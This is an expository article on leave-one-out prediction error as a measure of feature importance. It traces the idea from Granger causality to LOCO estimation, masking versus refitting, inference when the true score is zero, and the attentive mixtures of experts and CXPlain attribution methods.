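# Leave-one-out prediction error as a measure of how much an input contributes

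## Prediction error, Granger causality and the idea of withholding a source

Leave-one-out prediction error measures how much an input contributes to a prediction by how much the error grows when the input is withheld. Economists have compared predictions with and without an input since 1969, under the name Granger causality, and machine learning researchers now use the same comparison to find out which inputs a model's accuracy depends on.

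### Predictors, losses and attributions

A predictor is any rule, such as a fitted straight line or a neural network, that takes known quantities, called features, and returns a guess at an unknown one, called the target. A predictor of house prices might use floor area, age and postcode as features, with the sale price as the target. A loss function compares each guess with the true outcome and assigns a penalty. Squared loss is the square of the difference, so a guess of 300 (in thousands) for a house that sells at 310 gives a loss of 10² = 100. For predictors that return probabilities, the usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The prediction error is the average loss over many cases.

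A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one per feature, meant to express what each feature contributed. The input of interest is often larger than a single feature, so we use "source" to mean any input whose contribution we want to know, such as one feature, a group of features, a whole time series, or a passage of text given to a language model.

How much an input contributes can mean several things. It can mean how far the model's output would move if the input changed slightly, which gradient methods compute, or how far the output would move if the input were hidden. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) lists both kinds among the existing methods for time series, along with methods that read a network's internal attention weights, whose value as explanations researchers still dispute. As described there, these methods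 examine the model's output but not whether that output was correct.

The leave-one-out score measures how much worse a model predicts without a source, which can differ sharply from how much that source changes the output. Suppose a quirk in the training data makes a house-price model add 20,000 to its estimate whenever the street number is even. Changing the street number can then change the output a great deal, so any method based on output changes will give it a large score. But the street number carries no information about the price, so a model without it would predict no worse, and probably a little better. The leave-one-out score is also an average, so a source that matters enormously for one unusual house may barely change the error over ten thousand sales.

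### Granger's definition

The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed judging influence by prediction in a 1956 passage that Amblard and Michel (2012) quote in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*. His example was the temperature at nine in the morning in Boston and in Albany, which lies to the west. Weather there generally travels from west to east, so Albany's past should help predict Boston's temperature more than Boston's past helps predict Albany's. Calculating a coefficient for each direction would make it possible to check this. Wiener suggested the same treatment for brain waves, to find out which part of the brain drives which. In 1959 the physicist Dennis Gabor pointed out Wiener's work to the British economist Clive Granger, who was having difficulty with similar problems in economic data.

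Correlation was of little use for those problems, because it is symmetric. If two series move together, their correlation is the same whichever one leads, and it cannot reveal feedback, where each influences the other. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, offered a definition that has a direction built in. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and let U − X be the same information with the series X taken out. Write σ²(Y | U) for the variance of the error that the best unbiased least-squares predictor of Y makes when it uses U. Then X causes Y if

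σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

In words, X causes Y if one can predict Y better from all available information than from the same information without the past of X. If the inequality also holds with X and Y swapped, there is feedback. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is the prediction error without the source minus the error with it, with all other information kept. This is the leave-one-out score in its original setting. Granger's definition uses only the sign of this difference, but attributing a contribution to X also requires its size.

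The definition depends on two assumptions. The first is that a cause comes before its effect, or as Granger put it, "the future cannot cause the past". The prediction therefore uses only past values of X, which makes the result depend on how often X and Y are measured. If X affects Y after one day but both are recorded only every second day, the influence will look simultaneous.

The other assumption is that all relevant information is available. A cause in Granger's sense must hold information about the effect that no other series supplies, and we cannot check this against series we have not observed. Granger conceded that the use of U was the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definition and replaced it with a chosen set of series, D, which makes causality relative to D. Granger also settled for linear predictors, for variance as the measure of error, and for stationary series, whose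 statistical behaviour does not change over time. Granger called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

Each of these simplifications can change the conclusion. Amblard and Michel give an example for linearity. Suppose the next value of Y is a multiple of its present value, plus a multiple of the *square* of X, plus noise, with X drawn afresh from a normal distribution around zero at every step. X influences Y, but positive and negative values of X are equally likely and have the same effect, so no linear function of X improves the forecast. A linear test therefore misses the influence, while a predictor that can square its inputs detects it.

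Stationarity matters too, at least in economics. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, gives the example of exchange-rate regimes. Under the gold standard, monetary movements determined interest rates, whereas under floating rates, interest rates can affect the flow of currency. A single test across both periods would mix these two causal relationships.

The score measures only how much a source reduces the error left by the other information. If X and Y both rise in perfectly straight lines, for example, the past of either one predicts Y exactly. Withholding X then adds no error, and Granger saw no way to decide from his definition whether X was a cause.

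Granger called the concept "causality". Others named it "Granger causality" to distinguish it from causality in the sense of control. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* notes that even if money Granger-causes national output, the central bank can't necessarily use it to steer the economy. A later section covers whether the two assumptions make sense for a trained model.

### The test in practice

The usual test fits two models of Y. The restricted model predicts Y from its own past values, and the full model adds the past values of X. Both are ordinary linear regressions, with the number of lags chosen beforehand. If the full model's error variance is smaller by more than chance would explain, the analyst concludes that X Granger-causes Y.

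Say the restricted model has an error variance of 10 and the full model one of 8. The leave-one-out score is 10 − 8 = 2, in the squared units of Y. John Geweke, another econometrician, proposed in 1982 to take the logarithm of the ratio instead:

ln(10/8) ≈ 0.22.

The log ratio has no units, so recording Y in pence instead of pounds multiplies both variances and their difference by 10,000 but leaves the log ratio at 0.22. Geweke also showed that for jointly normal series, the index from X to Y, the index from Y to X and a term for simultaneous coupling add up to the total dependence between the two. This links the score to information theory. *Inferring the temporal structure of directed functional connectivity in neural systems* (2019) notes that in the same normal case, Granger causality coincides with transfer entropy, a measure of how much information the past of one series gives about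 the next value of another. The plain difference has the advantage of working the same way for any loss.

A fall from 10 to 8 may still be luck. Least squares can always set the new coefficients to zero, so adding lags of X never makes the fit to the same data worse and nearly always improves it slightly, even when X is noise. The standard safeguard is an F-test, which Murphy and Benavoli (2026), in *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels*, state as

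F = [(SSR_r − SSR_u) / (p_u − p_r)] / [SSR_u / (n − p_u)].

Here SSR_r and SSR_u are the sums of squared errors of the restricted and full models, p_r and p_u are their numbers of parameters, and n is the number of time points predicted. The same score of 2 can be strong or weak evidence, depending on n. With two lags of each series plus a constant, the restricted model has 3 parameters and the full model has 5. The variances of 10 and 8 serve as the average squared errors. With 100 time points, the sums are 1,000 and 800 and F is about 11.9, far above the roughly 3.1 needed at the conventional 5% level. With 20 time points, the sums are 200 and 160 and F is about 1.9, below the 3.7 then needed.

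Another safeguard is to measure both errors on data that was not used to fit either model. Adding a useless source then does not automatically reduce the error, and the score can be negative. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, report that Granger was disappointed to see Granger causality used mainly for tests within the sample, when he had meant it as a genuine forecasting exercise.

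### Why the other series have to be there

A test with only two series can easily give a misleading result. *Granger Causality*, an introduction for neuroscientists, describes the standard example, in which a third series drives both of the others with different delays. The series that receives the signal earlier then appears to cause the one that receives it later.

The size of the mistake is easy to work out in a simple case. Let Z be pure noise with variance 1. X repeats Z one step later and Y repeats it two steps later, each with separate noise of variance 1 on top:

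X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise,  Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise.

Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, because successive values of Y are independent, so the restricted model has an error variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The latest value of X contains Z(t−2), which is also part of the next value of Y. Half of the variance in X is signal and half is noise, so the best forecast of Y is half of X's last value, and the error variance drops to 1.5. X therefore gets a score of 0.5, or ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.29 as a log ratio, even though X has no effect on Y. If both models also include the past of Z, Z(t−2) is known exactly, the error variance is 1 with or without X, and X's score is zero.

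This version of the test, with the other series in both models, is called conditional Granger causality. It removes false links, but it also removes real links that are indirect. If X acts on W and W acts on Y, X has a positive score when W is missing from the data. Amblard and Michel observe that once W is included, the past of X adds nothing and its score falls to zero, even though X influences Y through W. A zero score therefore means that X adds nothing to the series already in the model.

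Including every available series has drawbacks too. The full model then has many coefficients to estimate, and *Causal Hierarchy in the Financial Market Network* warns that it easily overfits, that is, fits accidents of the sample. And no amount of data collection can reach Granger's U. Hendry argues that deleting some lags and checking the fit shows whether a variable is relevant within the chosen set, but cannot reveal causality unless that set is provably the universe of all variables. Hendry adds that studies often claim Granger causality from two-variable models anyway. The objection is sound, but it applies to claims of causality. The score can still measure how much a source improves prediction given a stated list of other sources, even if that list is incomplete.

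### From time series to features

Very little in the comparison depends on time. Amblard and Michel write it for any loss and any class of predictors: take the lowest average loss achievable with all the inputs, and compare it with the lowest achievable when some group of inputs is missing. To get from series to features, replace "the past of X" by "feature j", "the future of Y" by "the target", and "the past of Y and of the other series" by "the remaining features". The result is

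score of j = prediction error without j − prediction error with all features.

For the house-price model, one would fit it with and without floor area and take the difference in prediction error. Statisticians call the version that refits the model without the feature leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), and the next section gives its formulas. Unlike Granger causality, this measure does not depend on time order. Floor area does not precede the sale price the way Monday's interest rate precedes Tuesday's, and the formula allows someone to "predict" a cause from its effect.

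Work on neural networks brought a second definition of Granger causality, based on the prediction function instead of its error. In *Neural Granger Causality*, Tank, Covert and colleagues (2018) call one series non-causal for another if the function that predicts the second returns the same value whatever the past values of the first. If a network ignores an input in this way, removing that input doesn't reduce accuracy. But an input whose removal leaves accuracy unchanged can still affect the output, as the street numbers do in the house-price model.

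Regression analysts had long made much the same comparison using R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. If the target's variance is 20, models with error variances of 10 and 8 have R² values of 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the source lowers R² by 0.1, which is the score of 2 divided by 20. Murphy and Benavoli use a related measure of causal strength, dividing the score by the restricted model's error instead, which gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, the share of the remaining error that the source removes. The closest equivalent in machine learning is the ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system, such as a layer, a training step or a source of data, and report how far performance falls.

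The leave-one-out score differs from leave-one-out cross-validation. If the data is a table with a row for each house and a column for each feature, the score is computed by removing a column, while cross-validation removes a row, fits the model to the others and predicts the missing house. Cross-validation repeats this for every row, and the average loss estimates how well the whole model will do on new houses. It can be used to estimate each of the two errors in the score, but on its own it gives no information about any particular source.

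## How the leave-one-out score is defined and estimated

The two errors in the leave-one-out score depend on the predictors used. A poorly trained model may ignore a useful feature, which will then score near zero. Statisticians therefore first define the score for the best possible predictors, which makes it a property of the data, and then look for ways to estimate it with real models.

### The score under squared loss

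Write Y for the target, X for the feature of interest and Z for all the other features. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average of Y among cases with the same feature values. Let f be the best predictor that uses both X and Z, and g the best predictor that uses Z alone:

f = E[Y | X, Z],  g = E[Y | Z].

Here E means an average over the whole population and the bar means "given". The population score of X is

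ψ = E[(Y − g)²] − E[(Y − f)²].

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the score this way for any measure of predictive performance. The score ψ cannot be negative, because a predictor with access to X does not have to use it.

There are several equivalent ways to write ψ, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, set out. Split the reduced predictor's error into two parts, Y − g = (Y − f) + (f − g), then square and average:

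E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f)²] + E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(Y − f)(f − g)].

The last term is zero. Once the features are fixed, f − g is a constant, and Y − f averages to zero because f is the average of Y. So

ψ = E[(f − g)²].

The rise in error is therefore the mean squared gap between the two predictors. Dividing each error by the variance of the target, σ², gives the version in terms of R²:

ψ = σ² (R² with X − R² without X).

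ψ also equals the average variance that f still has when Z is held fixed. Engineers who study how uncertain inputs affect a simulation know this quantity as the total Sobol' index.

If f is linear, the score has a simple form. Let β be the coefficient of X. The best predictor without X has to replace X by its best guess from the other features, E[X | Z], so f − g = β(X − E[X | Z]) and

ψ = β² × E[(X − E[X | Z])²].

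In a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient, β², times the variance of X that the other features leave unexplained. Suppose a house's price, in thousands, rises by 2 for each extra square metre of floor area, and floor area has a variance of 400. If floor area is unrelated to the other features, its score is 4 × 400 = 1,600. If the number of rooms explains all but 100 of that variance, the score falls to 400, although an extra square metre still adds the same amount to the price. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the score by the unexplained variance, which gives β² = 4 in both cases.

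### Log loss and other losses

Under log loss, the best predictor returns the true probabilities given the features. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | X, Z), which measures how uncertain Y remains once the features are known. Without X, the lowest achievable loss is H(Y | Z). The score is the difference,

H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; X | Z),

which is the conditional mutual information between the target and the feature given the rest. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, point out this link. Transfer entropy, which the previous section mentioned, is the same quantity with the past of one series as X and the past of the other as Z.

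Whether a feature's score is zero can depend on the loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeat an example by Ewald and colleagues in which Y is normally distributed, one feature sets its mean and another, independent feature sets its variance. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, which the second feature doesn't affect, so that feature's score is zero. Its score under log loss is positive, because knowing it helps predict how widely Y will scatter. A feature can also be informative without improving classification accuracy. If a feature moves the probability of "yes" between 0.6 and 0.9, the best classifier predicts "yes" either way, so withholding the feature doesn't reduce accuracy.

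### Choices in withholding a source

The formulas above correspond to refitting, in which we train a new model without the source. Masking keeps the trained model and replaces the source's value with a baseline. The two methods can give different scores even when the model is perfect.

Suppose the target is the exclusive or (XOR) of two independent fair bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A model with both bits makes no errors, so under squared loss the score of the second bit is the error without it. A model refitted on the first bit alone can do no better than predict 1/2 every time, which gives an error of (1/2)² = 1/4. If we instead keep the original model and feed it a random second bit, it is wrong half the time, with a loss of 1 each time, so its average loss is 1/2.

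| How we withhold the second bit | Score |
|---|---|
| Refit on the first bit | 1/4 |
| Mask with one random draw and average the losses | 1/2 |
| Mask with two random draws and average the outputs before taking the loss | 3/8 |
| The same with very many draws | 1/4 |
| Mask with 0 every time | 1/2 |

The doubling also occurs beyond the XOR example. The reduced predictor g is the average of f over the values that X could take given Z. When one random draw replaces X, the output of f varies around that average as much as it does with the real value, which adds another ψ to the error. If we average the outputs from k draws before computing the loss, the extra error falls to ψ/k, so masking gives (1 + 1/k)ψ. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this for squared loss, provided that the model is the ideal f and the draws follow the distribution of X given the other features. They conclude that refitting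 and masking can estimate the same quantity, contrary to the common view that the two are not comparable.

That conclusion does not hold for every baseline. Suppose we mask the second bit with its mean, 1/2, a value that never occurs in the data. The formulas |a − b| and (a − b)² both compute XOR correctly for bits a and b. But at b = 1/2, the first always returns 1/2 and the second always returns 1/4, so their errors are 1/4 and 5/16. The score then depends on how the model behaves on inputs it was never trained on.

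We also have to choose whether to measure the change in error or the change in the model's output. For ideal predictors under squared loss, the two are equal, by the identity ψ = E[(f − g)²]. For real models they can have opposite signs. Suppose the house-price model is ideal except that it adds 20 (thousand) whenever the street number is even. Refitting without the street number removes this addition, which changes the output by 20 for half the houses. The mean squared change is 200, but the error falls by 200, so the leave-one-out score is −200.

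The score can also describe a single case. If a house sells for 310, and the models predict 300 with floor area and 280 without it, then withholding floor area raises the absolute error from 10 to 30, a score of 20 for that house. The original LOCO paper, Lei and colleagues' *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), provides intervals for such single-case scores. Since the outcome of a new case is unknown, the method first computes a range that should contain it, then finds the range of scores those outcomes would produce. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and six features, three of them useless, one useful feature affected the target only when its value was negative. Its intervals lay above zero only in that region, a pattern that an average over all cases would not show.

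We can also withhold a group of features at once, such as everything about a house's location. The formulas stay the same, with X standing for the whole group, but the group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. In the XOR example, each bit has a score of 1/4 and so does the pair, because the best prediction is 1/2 whether we withhold one bit or both. The reverse comparison gives one feature to a model that would otherwise have none. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, calls this leave-one-covariate-in. We call the fall in error the standalone score.

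### Estimating the score from data

In practice we have to replace f and g with fitted models. Lei and colleagues split the data at random into two halves. They use the same algorithm to fit one model with the feature and one without it on the first half. Then they compute the difference between the two models' absolute errors for every case in the second half. The mean of these differences is the estimated score, and their spread gives a confidence interval. For example, if the differences for 100 held-out houses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 8/√100 = 0.8 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6.

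A few extreme cases can dominate a mean, so Lei and colleagues also propose the median difference. One can test it with a sign test, which counts how often the model without the feature did worse. Their demonstration used 200 cases and 500 features, only five of which mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to half of the cases. It kept 17 features, including all five relevant ones. They then refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn. On the other half of the data, the intervals for the five relevant features were well above zero, while those for the other twelve were around zero.

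These intervals describe the two fitted models, and a different first half would give different models. Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell, in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016), note that when the algorithm selects its own features, the refitted model may contain quite different ones. The score then includes the effect of those substitutions. Such a score suits judging a particular model and training procedure, but someone studying a disease usually wants the population score.

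Williamson and colleagues estimate the population score with cross-fitting. They divide the data into, for example, five parts, fit both models on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Flexible models usually approach f and g slowly, but because f and g minimise the prediction error, small departures from them raise it only in proportion to the square of the departure. If the models converge fast enough and the true score is positive, the simple difference in errors therefore needs no correction and has a valid confidence interval. The mean squared gap between the fitted models does need a correction, even though it has the same population value.

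The simple difference can be negative, although the population score cannot. Call the mean squared distance between a fitted model and the ideal predictor its excess error. Under squared loss, the expected estimate is then

true score + excess error of the reduced model − excess error of the full model.

For a useless feature the true score is zero, so the estimated score is the difference between the two models' excess errors. In an ordinary regression with a noise variance of 10 and 100 training cases, each coefficient adds roughly 10/100 = 0.1 to the excess error. The full model has one more coefficient, so the useless feature gets a score of about −0.1 on average. The sign is less predictable with neural networks. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion explain in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) that two separately trained networks can reach different solutions with different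 errors, and the score includes this difference.

The score can also be estimated badly for useful features. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear target with 21 correlated features and estimated the score with random forests, which average many decision trees. They used the version of the score that should equal β² whatever the correlation. The estimates were too low, and they became worse as the correlation increased. Fitting a linear regression first, and a forest only to what it left unexplained, largely solved the problem. The forests had approximated f and g poorly, and no confidence interval based on held-out cases would reveal that.

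### The cost of refitting

Scoring d features takes d + 1 fits, and cross-fitting multiplies this by the number of parts. With 500 features and five parts, that is 2,505 fits. Scoring features in groups reduces the number of fits, but even a few refits of a large model can take too much compute.

Starting from the full model takes less compute than retraining from scratch. In *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024), Sun and Raskutti replace the withheld feature with its mean and continue training the full model for a small number of steps. Masking with the mean alone leaves a model that still relies on the missing feature and so fits the data poorly. The extra steps let the model make better use of the remaining features, and stopping early prevents overfitting. Sun and Raskutti prove error bounds for wide neural networks and for certain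 boosted decision trees. In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022), Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a single training step from the full model gave nearly the same results as complete retraining and was five times faster.

Another option is to predict the feature instead of the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues train a simple model of X given the other features, use it to draw replacement values, and average the full model's outputs over these draws. As we saw in the XOR example, this recovers the refitting score once we correct for the number of draws. It saves effort if the features have simpler relationships with one another than with the target, which is plausible in cases such as when they all come from the same measuring device. It is also more accurate for useless features. In a linear setting with normally distributed features, its bias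 for them shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of training cases, while the bias of refitting shrinks as 1/n.

Ensembles can avoid separate refits. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) describes a method by Gan and colleagues that trains many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and a random subset of the features, and averages their predictions. The error for a case is computed by averaging only the models that were not trained on that case, and a feature is withheld by also leaving out the models that used it. All the data can therefore be used for both training and testing.

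A weakness of this approach is that most of the small models may contain no useful features. If 5 of 500 features matter and each small model gets 20 features at random, about four in five models will contain none of the five. Liu and Zheng, in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), therefore sample high-scoring features more often in later rounds. This improves the predictions, but the scores then influence which models get trained, which could invalidate the confidence intervals. Cheng and Zheng prove that the intervals remain valid in large samples, under mild conditions on the ensemble. The score measures a feature's value to that ensemble, so it is of little help in explaining a different model.

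### When the true score is zero

Often the main question is whether a feature contributes anything at all, and this is where the usual confidence intervals fail. The population score is the average of a square, and squares behave differently near zero. Suppose that withholding a feature shifts every prediction by δ, so that the score is δ², and that we estimate δ with an error of e. The estimated score is

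(δ + e)² = δ² + 2δe + e².

If δ = 1 and e = 0.1, the estimate is off by 0.21. With a hundred times more data, e is typically ten times smaller and the estimate is off by about 0.02. If δ = 0, the corresponding errors are 0.01 and 0.0001, a hundredfold decrease instead of a tenfold one. These errors are also always positive, so they cannot follow the normal distribution that the usual confidence intervals assume. The difference in errors has a related problem, because as the two fitted models converge on the same predictor, their losses become nearly identical in every case, and the score and its standard error both approach zero.

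The intervals of Lei and colleagues avoid this because they apply only to the two fitted models. But a network trained without a feature may do worse only because its training run went badly, so the interval can lie above zero even when the feature is useless.

Williamson and colleagues propose measuring the two errors on separate halves of the data, each with its own fitted models. The noise in the two errors is then independent and no longer cancels, which makes the usual test valid but much weaker. In the example with 100 houses, a score of 2 had a standard error of 0.8. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 12, comparing 50 houses with the other 50 gives a standard error of √(144/50 + 144/50) = 2.4, so the same score is no longer distinguishable from zero. Williamson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the score exceeds a minimum worthwhile value, since in a large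 enough sample even a trivial contribution is statistically significant.

Verdinelli and Wasserman use all the data without splitting it, and extend each end of the interval by the standard deviation of Y divided by √n. They call this and the other available remedies ad hoc, and say they know of no interval that is valid for every value of the score without being needlessly wide when the score is zero.

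Several newer methods test whether the score is zero without solving the interval problem. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use a rank test to compare each case's loss under the real feature value with its loss under a redrawn one. The false-positive rate can exceed its nominal level by at most the difference between the model used for redrawing and the true distribution. On breast cancer data with an artificial useless feature added, the test controlled false positives and identified some of the real features, while tests based on widened intervals identified none. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) compares two replacements for the feature, one that uses only the other features and one that also uses the outcome. If the feature adds nothing, knowing the outcome should not improve the replacement.

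Other work changes the assumptions or the quantity tested. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) offers a randomization test that is valid in samples of any size and needs neither data splitting nor added noise. However, the test relies on an independence assumption that many datasets will not satisfy. In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) test whether the gap between the full and reduced functions is zero everywhere, instead of testing its average square. They use a smoothed version of the gap, whose estimate has a well-behaved distribution even when the gap is zero. They developed the test for predicting how much a treatment will help different patients, so it does not directly cover ordinary prediction.

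## Neural networks trained to report Granger-causal importance

Computing leave-one-out scores by refitting takes a separate training run for every input. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich published two methods, attentive mixtures of experts and CXPlain, that avoid this by training a neural network to output scores for each prediction. These methods brought Granger's name into feature attribution, and later researchers have mostly reused parts of them.

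### Attentive mixtures of experts

Many neural networks use attention. They compute a weight for each part of the input, with the weights adding up to one, and combine the parts in those proportions. *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinović and Karlen, 2018) points out that nothing in ordinary training makes the weights match importance, so reading them that way can be misleading, and that a network may end up putting all its weight on one source. Their method, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, trains the weights to match leave-one-out scores.

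The model contains one small network, called an expert, for each source. In a house-price model, one expert might see only the location, another only the floor area and a third only the age. Expert i returns its own prediction yᵢ and a hidden state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer before the prediction. Each expert also has a gate, another small network, which reads the hidden states and predictions of *all* the experts and computes the attention weight aᵢ. The final prediction is the weighted sum

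y = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ.

To find out what the weights should be, Schwab and colleagues train n + 1 further networks, the auxiliary predictors, at the same time. One of them predicts the target from all the hidden states, and each of the others does so with one expert's hidden state missing. Because each expert sees only its own source, removing its hidden state removes the source. For each training case, they compute

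Δᵢ = error without expert i − error with all experts,

which is the leave-one-out score for that case. The error is the absolute error for numerical targets and the log loss for classification. Dividing each difference by their total gives the target weights:

ωᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

Suppose that for one house the error is 10 with all three sources, 16 without location, 13 without floor area and 11 without age. The differences are 6, 3 and 1, so the target weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A penalty then pulls the attention weights towards these targets. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

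KL = Σ ωᵢ ln(ωᵢ / aᵢ).

If the gates give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.16. The penalty is zero when the weights match the targets. Training minimises (1 − α) times the prediction loss plus α times the average penalty, so a larger α puts more emphasis on matching the targets and less on accurate prediction.

Training each auxiliary predictor without one source is a form of refitting that takes little computation. But a model completely refitted without floor area could learn to extract more information about size from the remaining sources, while an auxiliary predictor has to use hidden states that the experts learned for a model with every source. The differences in error may therefore be larger than complete refitting would give.

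The number of auxiliary predictors grows in proportion to the number of sources. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with exact Shapley values, which need a model for every subset of the sources. But in the notes to their code, Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen report acceptable performance on standard hardware with fewer than 200 experts, so even a small image has to be divided into blocks of pixels.

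### What the attention weights measure

Schwab and colleagues treat an expert's attention weight as the importance of its source. The network's design does not guarantee that the two match, because every gate takes the hidden states of all the experts as input. A source can therefore affect the prediction by changing the weights of other experts, even if its own expert has almost no weight.

The XOR target from the previous section, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, provides an extreme case. Suppose expert 1 receives the first bit but always predicts 1, and expert 2 receives the second bit but always predicts 0. The gates have access to both bits through the hidden states, so they can give nearly all the weight to expert 1 when the bits differ and to expert 2 when they match. The final prediction is then almost perfect. But when the bits match, the weights are about 0 for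 expert 1 and 1 for expert 2, even though the answer depends equally on both bits.

The penalty discourages this solution but makes the network less accurate. Neither bit is useful alone, so the two differences are equal and both target weights are 1/2. But if the gates always return 1/2, the prediction is the average of a number that depends only on the first bit and one that depends only on the second. No such average can compute XOR, and the best one under squared loss is always 1/2. The network can therefore predict correctly or match the target weights, but not both.

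The weights also do not reflect the size of each expert's prediction. An expert with a weight of 0.1 that predicts 1,000 adds 100 to the final price, while one with a weight of 0.5 that predicts 0 adds nothing. The weights are therefore safer to read as estimates of the auxiliary predictors' leave-one-out scores than as each source's share of the final prediction.

We can test these estimates by measuring the average penalty on new data, which Schwab and colleagues call the mean Granger-causal error. This is useful because few attribution methods of the time came with a measure of their reliability. But a low error shows only that the gates agree with the auxiliary predictors, and the final prediction may use the sources differently.

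### Experiments with the mixtures

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a model trained to tell 8s from 3s. In each of 100 images, Schwab and colleagues masked the 10% of pixels that a method ranked most important, then measured the fall in the log odds of the original digit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to that digit. For example, a fall in p from 99% to 50% lowers the log odds by about 4.6. The comparison methods were LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by running a model on many altered copies of the input, here 10,000 per image. The mixture's rankings did about as well as SHAP's and took far less time to compute, because a trained mixture produces its weights along with its predictions.

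Mixtures with a lower Granger-causal error on test images also did better at finding important pixels. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the error indicates how far to trust the weights. The evidence is limited because they obtained two of the four mixtures by stopping training after 10 rounds. Those two mixtures had less training overall, which could also have made their pixel rankings worse.

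The second experiment predicted the next month's demand for prescription items at medical practices in England. The model's six experts covered past demand, online searches, weather, demographics, the economy and the labour market. Schwab and colleagues compared each method's scores with the target weights ω on 17,316 time series. Besides LIME and SHAP, they included DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, which they applied to a different network.

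| Method | Squared correlation with the target weights | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture trained with the penalty | 0.86 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 24 |
| Mixture trained without the penalty | 0.19 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 10,464 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 729,068 |

The gap between 0.86 and 0.19 shows that the penalty works and that untrained attention is a poor guide to predictive value. The comparison with the other methods is less informative, because the mixture was trained on this kind of target while the others measure something else. Schwab and colleagues themselves call the mixture's lead unsurprising. They could use only five altered copies per case for SHAP, because a hundred would have taken nine months of processor time, so its scores may be mostly noise.

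The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. The average percentage error on the full test set was 33.9% with the penalty, 33.1% without it and 32.8% for the best ordinary network. The 33.9% comes from a mixture with α = 0.04 and the correlation of 0.86 from one with α = 0.5, so no single model achieved both results. Schwab and colleagues recommend an α of around 0.05, which gave roughly 80% of the improvement in the weights while keeping most of the accuracy.

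In the third experiment, the model had to tell five types of cancer apart using the activity of 100 genes in 801 patients, with one expert per gene. Schwab and colleagues searched the medical literature for reports linking the ten genes with the highest average weight to the cancers, and found support for all ten. When the model was trained without the penalty, they found support for only two, because the attention had collapsed onto a single gene for each type of cancer, leaving only five genes with any weight.

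LIME and SHAP each scored eight out of ten, but the standard importance measure of random forests, a simpler method, also scored ten. It is hard to judge how impressive ten out of ten is without knowing how many of the other 90 genes a similar search would have supported. The penalty reduced the error rate here from 4.9% to 2.2%, but an ordinary network had an error rate of only 1.1%.

### CXPlain

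An attentive mixture can provide explanations, but the model has to be built as one from the start. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, NeurIPS 2019) removed this requirement by explaining any trained model through running it on masked inputs. The model can be a neural network, a random forest or a system whose inner workings are unknown.

The procedure first computes the model's loss on every training case, once with all features and then with each feature masked in turn. With N cases and p features, this takes N(p + 1) runs of the model, or 1.97 million runs for 10,000 images divided into 196 blocks. The model does not need to be retrained. The differences in loss, divided by their total, again give the target proportions ω. A second network, the explainer, then learns to predict these proportions from the input, using the same KL penalty as before.

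If we know the true outcome, we can compute the differences directly, without an explainer. The explainer is useful for new cases, where we don't know the outcome and so can't compute the loss. It also requires only one run per case, whereas masking requires p + 1. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the method as turning explanation into an ordinary supervised learning task.

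Schwab and Karlen mask features with zeros or with the average value, and in text they delete the word. As explained in the previous section, scores from such masking can differ from those of refitting. Zeros are a questionable baseline for handwritten digits, where zero means a blank pixel. Masking the blank left side of a 3 with zeros changes nothing, so that area gets a score of zero, even though the lack of ink there distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Schwab and Karlen recommend zeros only where zero has no special meaning, and mention baselines that follow the feature's distribution as a more principled option.

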